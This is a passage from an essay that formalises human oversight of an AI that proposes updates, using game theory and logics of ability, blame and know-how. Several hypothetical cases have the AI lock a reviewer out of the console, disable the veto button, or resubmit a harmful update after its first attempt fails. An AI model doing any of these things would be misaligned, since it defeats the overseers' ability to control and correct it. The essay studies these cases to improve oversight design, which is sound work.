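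The equal split depends on the veto being reliable. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of getting an update out despite a veto. If an update goes out with the human's consent, v is now 0.2 for the AI alone and still 0 for the human alone, so the AI's share is 0.6 and the human's is 0.4. When two parties acting together can make an outcome certain or impossible, the human's share is

1/2 + (h − a)/2,

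where h and a are the probabilities with which the human and the AI can secure the outcome alone. The share therefore reflects differences in what the two parties can secure, but not how carefully either uses that ability.

### Adding reviewers

Now suppose n human reviewers must all approve the AI's proposal. A release needs all n + 1 parties, and whoever joins last contributes 1 while everyone else contributes 0. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(n + 1). The humans' total rises from 1/2 with one reviewer to 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

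The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf devised to study weighted voting, also averages an agent's marginal contributions, but it gives equal weight to every coalition of the other agents instead of every order of joining. With n reviewers, there are 2ⁿ possible coalitions of the parties other than a given one. That party makes a difference only to the coalition that contains all the others, so its index is 1/2ⁿ. This is the probability that its decision would matter if each of the others decided by tossing a fair coin.

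| Reviewers | Shapley value of each party | Humans' total | Banzhaf index of each party | Humans' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/1,024 | about 0.01 |

With ten reviewers, the humans appear to have over 90% of the control by one measure and about 1% by the other. But whether there is one reviewer or ten, the humans as a group can block any update and can't guarantee a release. The AI can also withhold a proposal in both cases, although its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

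The shares also depend on the voting rule. If only a unanimous veto can block an update, a release requires the AI and at least one consenting reviewer. With n reviewers, the AI's Shapley value is then n/(n + 1), and the humans' total falls to 1/3 with two reviewers and 1/4 with three, even though the humans as a group can still block every update. A company could therefore raise the human share it reports by requiring more signatures, or lower it by letting any reviewer approve an update alone.

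We might reply that these calculations use the wrong players. To compare the humans' control with the AI's, we should treat the humans as one player. Their share is then 1/2 for any number of reviewers and under either voting rule. This removes the inflation and shows that adding up individual Shapley values doesn't measure a group's share. I would not conclude from the example alone that shares of control are meaningless.

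To fix the players, though, we have to decide who belongs to "the humans". The engineers who trained the AI might count as humans, as part of the AI's side, or as a third player. We also have to decide whether an AI system with separate models for writing, testing and proposing updates is one player or three. If all three models are necessary and we count them separately, a single human reviewer's share falls to 1/4. Treating several people as one player also assumes that they can act together, but three reviewers who must all veto may be unable to coordinate without talking to each other. With only two players, both necessary, each share is always 1/2, so the shares can't help us compare such systems.

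### Blame over many decisions

An AI system may make a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents that act together over time and earn a joint reward. It defines the group's inefficiency as the difference between the best expected reward the agents could have earned and the expected reward from their actual policies. A coalition's value is how much its members could improve the expected reward by changing their policies while everyone else's stayed the same.

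"On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" proves that no method of dividing blame can satisfy four desirable properties at once: efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom (which it calls invariance) and performance monotonicity. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that gives an equal or better result, if the others' policies stay the same.

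The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, 0.9 if either chooses 1, and the maximum of 2 otherwise. If both choose 0, they fall 2 short of the maximum, and either could have prevented this by choosing 2, so efficiency and symmetry give each a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, they fall only 1.1 short. But the second agent can no longer improve the result, so its blame is 0 and the first agent's blame rises from 1 to 1.1, even though it made a better choice.

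The same thing happened in an experiment that resembles human oversight. One agent moved across a grid where some squares carried a penalty, and a second could override it for a small penalty. The second agent planned its interventions by predicting how the first would behave. Accurate predictions led to the best results, but they didn't give the second agent the least blame under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. If people judged a human supervisor this way, the supervisor could sometimes reduce their blame by misjudging the AI.

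The Banzhaf index gives the same results as the Shapley value for two agents, but with more agents it can assign more blame than there is inefficiency. If any two of three agents could together have prevented a loss of 1, the index assigns each of them 1/2, for a total of 1.5. A simpler method is to blame each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. This satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame when improving the outcome requires at least two agents to change their actions, as with the fishermen.

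Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each coalition, it takes the improvement the members could have made and divides it equally among those who add something to at least one coalition. It then averages over all coalitions with at least one member. In the example with two agents, the first agent's blame is 1 when both choose 0 and falls to about 0.73 when it chooses 1. The disadvantage is that 0.37 of the 1.1 loss is then assigned to neither agent. The method also guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the same agents remain able to contribute. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best.

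A year later, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) turned from average performance to particular events. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. If the antidote goes into the water and the victim dies from the wine, Halpern's later definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the death. The paper's definition takes account of what each agent knew when it acted and counts only the assassin's choice as a cause.

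Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and takes the first. Under their version of Chockler and Halpern's definition, his degree is 1 if he would have given up after missing that chance, but only 1/2 if he would have used the second. The more determined assassin is less responsible because we have to change two of his actions to save the victim. Under their revised definition, an agent's own further misdeeds no longer lower its degree, so both assassins get 1. The same correction would matter for an AI that resubmits a harmful update whenever its first attempt fails.

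Shapley-style credit is also used to train groups of AI agents, according to the literature review in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025). *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) treats the full calculation as intractable for the systems it studies, so it approximates an agent's credit by removing that agent from a completed run and measuring how far the reward falls. This approximation is close to the but-for test. In the release example, it would give the AI and the human a credit of 1 each, again adding up to 2.

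## What an agent can enforce: coalition logic, ATL and STIT

We can tell in advance whether a human could stop an update. A game form lists the agents, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. It leaves out what the agents want and what they usually do. The release example is a game form because the AI chooses P, the human chooses V, and the release equation assigns an outcome to each of the four combinations.

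A coalition can enforce a set of outcomes if its members have a joint action that leads into that set whatever everyone else does. Logicians also say that the coalition is effective for the set. In symbols, coalition C is effective for X if

there is a σ such that, for every τ, o(σ, τ) is in X,

where σ is a joint action of C, τ is a joint action of everyone else, and o gives the outcome. In these terms, the human and the AI are each effective for "no release" but not for "release", and together they are effective for both.

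We can't work out what the pair can enforce from what each can enforce alone. Suppose the release server breaks down, so nothing can go out. The human can still enforce "no release" and still can't enforce "release", and the AI's powers are unchanged too. But the pair could enforce "release" together before the breakdown, and now they can't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates effectivity with the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes, so the three large countries could adopt one together. Luxembourg's vote never mattered for these proposals, because the other countries' votes couldn't add up to 11. The entry also says that a coalition with fewer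 than 12 votes can't rule out anything. That seems wrong if a proposal fails whenever it gets fewer than 12 votes. France and Belgium together had six votes, which left only 11, so they could block any proposal. Blocking took six votes and adopting took 12, an asymmetry like the one between a veto and a release.

### Coalition logic

Pauly (2002) developed a logic of effectivity in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*. The formula [C] φ means that coalition C can enforce φ. If r stands for "the update is released", then [human] ¬r, [AI] ¬r and [human, AI] r are true, while [human] r and [AI] r are false.

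Some of the axioms are simple. No coalition can enforce a contradiction, and a coalition that can enforce φ can also enforce anything that follows from φ. The most important axiom is superadditivity, which lets separate coalitions combine their powers:

if [C] φ and [D] ψ, then [C ∪ D] (φ and ψ), provided that C and D have no members in common.

For example, suppose one engineer can block changes to the AI's code and another can block changes to its settings. Together they can keep both unchanged, because each can block changes without the other's help.

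Superadditivity also implies that opponents can't have contradictory powers. If the human could enforce "no release" and the AI could enforce "release", the two together could enforce both at once, which is impossible. So if the human has a veto that works whatever the AI does, the AI can't enforce release.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) points out that coalition logic assumes agents are independent, meaning any action available to one coalition can be combined with any action available to a separate one. This assumption can fail, for example if the two engineers share a login that only one can use at a time. Each can then freeze their own part, but they can't freeze both. A more worrying case is an AI that can lock the human out of the console. We could model the veto as a button that does nothing when the AI has locked it, but then the human can't enforce "no release". If we instead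 say the veto is unavailable during a lockout, the agents are no longer independent.

The logic can also describe who is indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an agent a weak veto player for an outcome if every coalition that can enforce the outcome includes that agent. The human and the AI are both weak veto players for a release. No country was a weak veto player for adopting a Commission proposal, since any five countries had at least 13 votes.

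Effectivity is more stable than the measures based on what happened. When any of three reviewers could block an update, each had a degree of responsibility of 1 for a release but only 1/3 for a unanimous veto. In coalition logic, each reviewer can enforce "no release" in both cases. Adding reviewers inflated the humans' power when we added up their Shapley values, but it doesn't change what they can enforce as a group. They can still block any update and still can't guarantee a release.

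### Strategies over time

Coalition logic describes one round of choices at a time, but an AI may propose updates every day. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), model repeated choices using a set of states. In each state, every agent chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy specifies an agent's move after every possible sequence of states.

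Their logic, ATL for short, has a strategy quantifier, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the members of A have strategies that guarantee ψ whatever the other agents do. Here ψ describes a course of events, using one of three operators:

- X φ (next): φ is true in the next state.
- G φ (always): φ is true now and in every later state.
- φ U χ (until): χ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then.

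"Eventually φ", or F φ, is short for "true U φ". The table applies these operators to the release example, starting from a day when nothing has been released. H stands for the human.

| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ X ¬r | The human can prevent the next release | Yes |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ X ¬r | The AI can prevent the next release | Yes |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ X r | The human can guarantee a release | No |
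| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ X r | The AI can guarantee a release | No |
| ⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩ X r | The two together can guarantee a release | Yes |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ G ¬r | The human can prevent releases for ever | Yes |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F r | The AI can get an update out eventually | No |

"Until" can express conditions such as "nothing goes out until the tests have finished". If t means that the tests have finished, this condition is written ¬r U t. A human with a veto can't guarantee it if the AI runs the tests, because the formula requires the tests to finish and the AI might never run them. If the human runs the tests, they can guarantee it by vetoing every update until the tests finish.

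Older temporal logics could express that an outcome was possible, but not who could bring it about. Alur and colleagues give the example of a processor that must not be permanently shut out of a memory cell. The older logics could express only that the processors could always cooperate to give it access. ATL can express the stronger requirement that the processor can get access whatever the others do. "It is possible to shut the system down" can likewise mean that the human can shut it down whatever the AI does, or only that the human and the AI can do so together.

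What an agent can enforce may also change from state to state. In another of Alur and colleagues' examples, a train asks to enter a railway crossing, and a controller grants, denies or delays the request. Until the controller grants permission, the controller can keep the train out for ever. Afterwards the train decides whether to enter, and the controller can't stop it. A human who has approved an update and can't recall it is in the same position.

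An AI's move can also affect how much power the human has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operator, introduced by Goranko and Enqvist in 2018, for the ability to secure one result while leaving the other agents able to achieve any of several others. For example, the human can bring about either a release or no release if the AI proposes an update, but has only one possible outcome if it proposes nothing. A designer could use this operator to require that an AI do its work while keeping the human's options open. A requirement about the work alone would not ensure this.

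### One strategy or a reply to every move

Suppose the AI submits either a sound update or a flawed one, and the human wants to release it if it is sound and block it if it is flawed. The human has a correct reply to each of the AI's moves. But if they have to decide before the AI submits, say by freezing releases over a holiday, neither releasing nor blocking is correct in both cases.

Game theorists distinguish these two kinds of power by the order of the quantifiers:

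- α-effectivity: the coalition has one action that works against every action of the others.
- β-effectivity: for every action of the others, the coalition has some action that works.

An α-effective coalition is always β-effective, but the holiday case shows that the converse is false. Coalition logic and ATL use the stronger notion, α-effectivity. If the human can see what the AI has submitted before choosing, the difference disappears, because "veto it if it is flawed" is then a single strategy that works against both moves (provided the human can tell whether an update is flawed).

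Alur and colleagues show the same effect with a process that sets a variable x and an environment that sets a variable y. The environment has a strategy for keeping the two variables equal if it can react to the new value of x within the same step, but not if it has to choose y independently. Yet the same sequences of states are possible in both cases.

The distinction doesn't matter to a human who only wants to stop a release, because a veto works against every move. The power to stop everything is therefore much easier to provide than the power to make the right decision each time, so a company that shows its staff can halt the AI hasn't yet shown that they can review its work.

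### What an agent sees to

A human who approves every update still satisfies ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ X ¬r each morning, because the formula describes what they can do. Philosophers developed the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, to describe what agents actually do. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action Theories*, classify STIT among the theories that identify an action with its result, so "the human sees to it that nothing goes out" doesn't specify which button they press.

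STIT represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A point in the tree is a moment, and a complete path through the tree is a history. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups called choice cells. The agent selects a cell by acting, but chance and the other agents determine which history in the cell occurs.

The Chellas operator, named after Brian Chellas, is true of an agent and a statement φ if φ holds in every history in the cell the agent has chosen. By this definition everyone sees to it that the sun rises, since it rises in every history. According to the encyclopedia article *STIT logic*, John Horty and Nuel Belnap distinguished this from a deliberative operator, which requires the choice to make a difference: φ must also be false in at least one history that passes through the moment. Chin and colleagues exclude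 foregone conclusions from their definition of control for a similar reason.

In the release example, suppose the AI and the human choose at the same moment, giving four histories. If the human vetoes, the human's cell contains two histories, neither with a release. The human therefore deliberatively sees to it that there is no release, because a release was possible. If the human doesn't veto, the human's cell contains one history with a release and one without, so the human sees to neither outcome.

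The result changes if the AI moves first. Once a proposal is waiting, the human can guarantee a release by letting it pass, so the human alone sees to it that the update goes out. The AI doesn't, because a veto was still possible when it made the proposal. If the AI proposes nothing, it is already settled that nothing will go out, so a human who vetoes anyway no longer deliberatively sees to that outcome. The same choices, under the same release equation, can therefore count as different actions depending on their order. This makes STIT a poor basis for comparing the parties' control, since the last mover tends to get credit for the outcome.

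In a single round of choices, a coalition can enforce φ in coalition logic exactly when, in STIT, it has a choice by which it would see to φ in Chellas's sense. ATL evaluates this ability at a state, before anyone has acted, while STIT evaluates the action at a moment and on a particular history. *Coalition games over Kripke semantics* studies a logic that is more expressive than coalition logic, and informally discusses how that logic might describe one agent's power over another.

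### Blame for what one could have prevented

In 2018 a four-year-old boy in California accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a gun as a convicted felon and for endangering a child. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use the case to distinguish two kinds of responsibility. By keeping a gun, the grandfather guaranteed that he would break the law on possession, which is responsibility in the STIT sense. He did not guarantee the girl's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away, which is the second kind of responsibility.

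Naumov and Tao define blameworthiness so that it covers the girl's death. A coalition is blameworthy for φ if φ is true and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. The table compares this definition with deliberative STIT for the case where the AI and the human choose at the same time. It lists only the smallest groups that meet each definition.

| AI proposes (P) | Human vetoes (V) | Released (R) | Who sees to the outcome | Who is blameworthy for it |
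|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only the two together | The human and the AI, each alone |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The human | Only the two together |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The AI | Only the two together |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The human and the AI, each alone | Only the two together |

A human who lets a harmful update pass doesn't see to its release but is blameworthy for it, which seems right. The second row is harder to accept. Suppose the AI proposes an urgent security fix and the human vetoes it. The human sees to it that the fix doesn't go out, and without the veto it would have gone out. Yet the definition doesn't count the human as blameworthy, because the AI could have proposed nothing, in which case the fix wouldn't have gone out even without a veto.

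Naumov and Tao make this feature explicit in an axiom they call fairness. If a coalition is blameworthy for an outcome on one occasion, it is blameworthy whenever that outcome occurs in the same game. The blame depends on the outcome and on what the coalition could have enforced, but not on what the other agents did. We can avoid the security fix problem by modelling the choices in sequence. Once the proposal is waiting, the human can guarantee a release, and so is blameworthy in the game that starts at that point.

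Another axiom, joint responsibility, resembles superadditivity. If one engineer could have prevented any change to the code and another could have prevented any change to the settings, the two together are blameworthy when either kind of change is released. Blame also extends to every group that contains a blameworthy one. If the human is blameworthy for a release, so is the group of the human and a colleague with no access to the system, so we should look for the smallest blameworthy group.

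### How much prevention would have cost

Naumov later added the cost of prevention. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, call a coalition blameworthy to degree s if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome at a total cost of at most s. Their opening example is the death of a two-year-old girl in Foshan, China, in 2011. A van ran her over, and 18 people passed by before someone helped.

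The simplified model has three passers-by, each of whom can help at a cost of 1,000 yuan or ignore her for free. Either of the first two could save her, but the third arrives too late. If nobody helps, each of the first two is blameworthy to degree 1,000 and to no lower degree, while the third isn't blameworthy to any degree. The word "degree" is slightly confusing, because a higher number means that prevention cost more, which is a reason for less blame.

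If a veto takes two hours of paperwork and each hour counts as one unit, the human is blameworthy to degree 2 for a harmful release. If the AI could have prevented the release by withholding a proposal, without any sacrifice, it is blameworthy to degree 0. If three reviewers can block an update only by all vetoing it, and each veto takes two hours, the group is blameworthy to degree 6 and no reviewer is blameworthy alone.

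These figures count everything the agent would have to give up to prevent the outcome, which Cao and Naumov call the absolute sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the relative sacrifice, or how much more the agent would give up by preventing the outcome than by doing what they did. Cao and Naumov illustrate the difference with a passer-by who is on his way to buy a wheelchair for his ill child, also for 1,000 yuan. If he spent the money on the girl instead, his relative sacrifice would be zero, although he would be giving up a lot. They think relative sacrifice suits other cases better, such as a company that skimps on safety when a small extra expense could have prevented an accident. A reviewer who spends two hours writing a report in favour of a harmful update, when a veto would have taken the same time, seems closer to the company, because the relative sacrifice is zero and the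 two hours needed for a veto hardly excuse the reviewer.

### What a 99.9% reliable veto is worth

In ATL an agent either has a strategy that always works or doesn't. If a veto fails once in a thousand times, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ X ¬r is false, just as it would be if the human had no veto at all. Chen and Lu, in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* (2007), address this by adding a probability to the strategy quantifier. In their logic, PATL, the formula

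⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥p [ψ]

means that coalition A has a strategy that makes the probability of ψ at least p, whatever the others do. With a 99.9% reliable veto, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.999 [X ¬r] is true. In Mu and Najib's snowy junction example, braking gives each car a guarantee of this kind against a crash.

Chen and Lu also allow agents to choose their moves at random. This helps the human who has to decide on an update before knowing whether it will be sound or flawed. Neither choice guarantees the right result, but the human can be right with probability 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, whichever update the AI submits.

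We still have to choose the threshold p. If we set it at 0.99, a veto that works 98.9% of the time counts the same as no veto, and one that works 99.1% of the time counts the same as a perfect one. Reporting the highest probability that the human can guarantee would be more informative. However, Chen and Lu note that in some games an agent can get as close as it likes to the best probability but can't reach it.

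The number also depends on the time period. Suppose the AI proposes an update every working day, the human always vetoes it, and each veto independently works 99.9% of the time. The probability that no update goes out over k working days is 0.999ᵏ. It stays above 99% for ten days but falls to about 78% over 250. If updates must be blocked forever, the probability is zero. Mu and Najib use a version of PATL with time limits, which avoids this result, but the modeller has to choose the limit.

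Probabilities also weaken superadditivity. Suppose one reviewer can keep out security flaws with probability 0.9, and another can keep out licensing violations with probability 0.9. Together they can guarantee only a 0.8 probability of keeping out both, because their failures may occur at different times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of superadditivity still holds if chance determines only whether a joint action fails altogether, since the agents then achieve both goals whenever the action succeeds.

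PATL can model unreliable equipment, but it still evaluates a strategy against the worst case of what the other agents might do. If the AI proposes an update on 90% of days, a human who never vetoes will see a release on 90% of days. Yet the highest probability of a release that the human can enforce is zero, because the AI could propose nothing. If we treat the AI as a source of chance instead of a player, the human can enforce a release with probability 0.9, which equals the total causal effect.

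The better treatment depends on whether we trust the AI's past behaviour to continue. Suppose an AI could disable the veto button but has never done so. The veto guarantees nothing if we treat the AI as a player, but it still counts as 99.9% reliable if we treat the AI as a source of chance and estimate its behaviour from the logs.

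## Knowing how to act as a condition on control

Suppose a lock opens to one of 1,000 codes and stays shut permanently after one wrong attempt. The code is 417, but the person at the keypad doesn't know that. Only 417 would open the lock, so whether it opens depends on what they type. Under ATL, which assumes that agents always know the current state, they can enforce opening. But they have a 99.9% chance of failing if they try to open it, so they don't control whether it opens in any useful sense.

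Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007), in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe a robber in the same position, who would be trapped in a bank vault by entering a wrong code. In ATL, the robber counts as having this strategy: if the code is 000, type 000; if it is 001, type 001; and so on. The strategy never fails, but nobody can follow it without knowing the code.

### Strategies a person can follow

Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if, for all the agent knows, either could be the actual one. We write this as q ~ q′. A strategy s is uniform if it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart:

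if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′).

The 1,000 possible codes give 1,000 situations that look the same from the keypad, so a uniform strategy has to type the same code in all of them. This rules out the robber's strategy, but as Jamroga and Ågotnes point out, it doesn't solve the problem. "Type 417" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The person even knows that some such strategy works, because one of the codes must be right, but doesn't know which one.

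Philosophers call these two kinds of knowledge *de dicto* and *de re*. If K means "the agent knows that", the difference lies in the order of the symbols:

- *De dicto*: K ∃x (x opens the lock). The agent knows that some code works.
- *De re*: ∃x K (x opens the lock). There is a code that the agent knows to work.

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones below it.

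| What the agent has | Example at the lock |
|---|---|
| A strategy that they know to work | Somebody has told them the code |
| Knowledge that some uniform strategy works | They know only that there is a code |
| A uniform strategy that works, perhaps without knowing it | The keypad works, but they suspect that it is broken |
| A way of acting that would work, whether or not any uniform strategy describes it | Nobody has set the code yet, but they may happen to type the right one |

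At the middle levels, an agent can, strangely, gain a strategy just by waiting. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe. Once the banker has set it, the robber has one, without having learned anything. Only the top level seems to count as control.

### Logics of know-how

Adding the operator K does not fix ATL, because "the person knows that they can enforce opening" is true at the lock even if we allow only uniform strategies. Yanjing Wang's survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) explains why. Putting K in front of an ATL formula gives K ∃x, but know-how requires K between "there is a strategy" and "it guarantees the outcome". ATL expresses both phrases with a single operator, so K cannot go between them.

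Jamroga and Ågotnes solve this by evaluating a formula in a whole set of situations at once. An agent has "constructive knowledge" of how to open the lock if one strategy opens it in every situation the agent considers possible. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, instead add a separate operator, H, for know-how. A coalition C knows how to achieve φ in situation w if

there is a joint action s of C such that, for every w′ ~ w, every result of s in w′ satisfies φ.

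Their operator S, for merely having a strategy, depends only on the actual situation w. At the lock, S(open) and K S(open) are true, but H(open) is false. H(shut) is true, because the person can keep the lock shut by walking away.

For a coalition, Naumov and Tao count two situations as indistinguishable only if no member can tell them apart, which in effect assumes that the members pool what they know. If one person knows that a lock's three-digit code starts with 4 and another knows that it ends in 17, neither knows how to open the lock, but the pair does. This definition overstates what people know how to do when they can't talk to each other. Three reviewers may each notice one harmless-looking part of a serious flaw, and they would then count as knowing how to catch it even if they never shared what they noticed. *Representing Strategies* (2016) makes a related point about uniform strategies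 for groups, which require each member to know their own part but not the joint plan.

The logic also idealises individuals. In it, an agent who doesn't know how to do something always knows that they don't, so the logic can't represent a reviewer who wrongly believes they can spot flaws.

Wang had earlier proposed a conditional operator, Kh(ψ, φ), in *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015). It means that the agent has a plan that always achieves φ when ψ holds. For example, everyone knows how to open the lock given that the code is 417, but not given only that it has a code. The plan is a fixed sequence of actions. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) describes a further requirement, strong executability, which means that each step must be possible however the earlier steps turn out.

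An agent following a fixed sequence of actions can't use what it learns while acting. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) therefore allows plans that branch. In its example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills are certain to work only if there is no allergy, and surgery is an option only if there is one. Without a test, the doctor knows that some treatment works but not which. If a test is available, the doctor knows how to cure the pain even before running it, because testing and then choosing a treatment works whether or not the patient has the allergy.

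Wang noticed that this approach leads to its own kind of omniscience, since an agent who has a good plan automatically knows how to carry it out. Whether a reviewer knows how to block a flawed update then depends on what we mean by "indistinguishable". A sound update and a flawed one contain different code, so a reviewer who can read both has different evidence in each case. That reviewer may count, under this logic, as knowing how to block the flawed update even if they would never find the flaw. To describe a real reviewer, we have to treat two updates as indistinguishable when that person can't tell them apart in the time available.

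### Two values for empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that the person's actions can carry into the result. It has two values for the lock. If we fix the code at 417 and calculate from outside, typing 417 opens the lock and typing 418 doesn't. The person can reach two distinguishable results, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Every other code gives the same answer, so the average over all codes is also 1 bit.

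Now we calculate from the person's own position, where all 1,000 codes are equally likely. Salge and colleagues call the result context-free empowerment. It uses a channel averaged over the possible states r of the world:

p(s | a) = Σ p(s | a, r) p(r).

Whichever code a the person types, the lock opens with probability 1/1,000. The result therefore carries no information about the action, and empowerment is 0 bits. (If the person may also walk away, it rises to about 0.0005 bits.)

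Both figures are correct. The 1 bit describes what someone who knew the code could do at this keypad, and the 0 bits describe what this person can do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that assuming perfect information about the world is like calculating the agent's empowerment from an outside perspective, and that this assumption gives the highest possible value. Partial knowledge gives values between the two.

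| What the person knows | Best chance of opening the lock | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the code | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| The first digit | 1% | 0.005 bits |
| The first two digits | 10% | 0.055 bits |
| The whole code | 100% | 1 bit |

The whole code contains about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and the person needs all of it to gain 1 bit of empowerment. The first two digits make up two thirds of that information but provide only about a twentieth of the empowerment.

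With Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, we don't have to choose between two channels. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, calculate it from a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. Someone who doesn't know the code would guess, so their ignorance lowers their chance of attaining "open" to 0.001. But the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the model predicts the person's behaviour.

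### Blame only for what one knew how to prevent

Naumov and Tao originally considered an agent blameworthy for any outcome the agent had a strategy to prevent. By that definition, our person would be blameworthy if somebody suffocated behind the locked door. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) adds that the agent must have known how to prevent the outcome, meaning that the same action would have prevented it in every situation the agent couldn't distinguish from the actual one.

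In their example, a self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. Whether the driver of a car can avoid it by accelerating or by slowing down depends on the truck's speed, which she can't judge. She slows down, and they collide. She isn't blameworthy, although accelerating would have prevented the collision. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be blameworthy for slowing down.

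Only what the agent knows before acting counts, so learning afterwards what would have worked doesn't make anyone blameworthy. But the agent doesn't need to know that the outcome happened. For example, a murderer is to blame even if they never learn that the victim died.

This condition ignores degrees of certainty. If the driver had been 99% sure that accelerating would work and had slowed down anyway, she still wouldn't be blameworthy under it, because accelerating would have failed in one of the situations she considered possible. The definition also seems to excuse people who avoid finding out, such as a driver who switches off a radio that would have told her the speed. Fervari and colleagues' branching plans suggest a remedy. If the model includes listening to the radio as an earlier step, she did know how to avoid the collision, by listening and then choosing accordingly.

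### Beckers's conditions

Beckers uses probabilities instead of certain knowledge. An agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold. The agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that another action would have avoided responsibility. Beckers assumes that an AI system meets the control condition whenever its program runs correctly. The third condition, the epistemic one, holds if some alternative

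1. would have made the outcome less likely, or
2. would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

All these probabilities are the agent's own.

Beckers objects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach because it considers only whether the action made the outcome more likely. Suppose each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot. No member believes that their shot raises the probability of death, so on their approach nobody is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under the second clause, each member is responsible for a death they helped to cause, because they could have lowered their probability of causing it by not shooting.

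Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that they never defined moral responsibility. Beckers assembled the definition from their accounts of causation and blameworthiness. Friedenberg and Halpern offer another way to avoid the gap, by blaming the squad as a group for not coordinating and then dividing the blame among the shooters. When coordination is practically impossible, the group's blame is close to zero, while Beckers still holds each shooter responsible. I find Beckers's answer more convincing here, though responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, which would also take costs into account.

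There is a separate dispute about the causal condition. In a case adapted from Halpern and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner because B didn't. Under Halpern's later definition, A's loading the gun is part of a cause of the death, since the prisoner would have lived if A hadn't loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers thinks this is plainly wrong, because nobody fired the gun that A loaded.

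Braham and van Hees's NESS test avoids that result, but it gives a wrong result in another case, even after Beckers extends it to indirect causes. Suppose one assassin doesn't shoot and a second assassin kills the victim. If the first had shot, the victim would have collapsed and the second bullet would have missed. The extended test therefore counts the first assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of death. Beckers's own version, the counterfactual NESS test, also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. Shooting would have caused the death along part of that path, so this test doesn't count the failure to shoot as a cause.

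Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call Braham and van Hees's work perhaps the closest to their own, but point to problems with using the NESS test to define causation. According to Beckers, Braham and van Hees admit that their test can't handle people with conditional plans, such as someone who will step in only if the killer hesitates, but say this doesn't matter when the question is whether the killer is responsible. Beckers objects that this keeps only the sensible results of a theory.

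### A reviewer who can't tell good updates from bad

Suppose an AI submits an update every day, 10% of its updates are flawed, and the reviewer, who might be a person or another AI system, can't tell which. The reviewer's veto always works, so their choice makes the largest possible difference to whether an update goes out. But their only uniform strategies that don't involve chance are to pass everything and to veto everything. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, whether the reviewer is blameworthy for a mistake depends on how we describe the mistake.

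| Outcome | Action known to prevent it | Blameworthy if it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed update goes out | Veto | Yes |
| A sound update doesn't go out | Let it pass | Yes |
| The reviewer makes the wrong decision | None | No |

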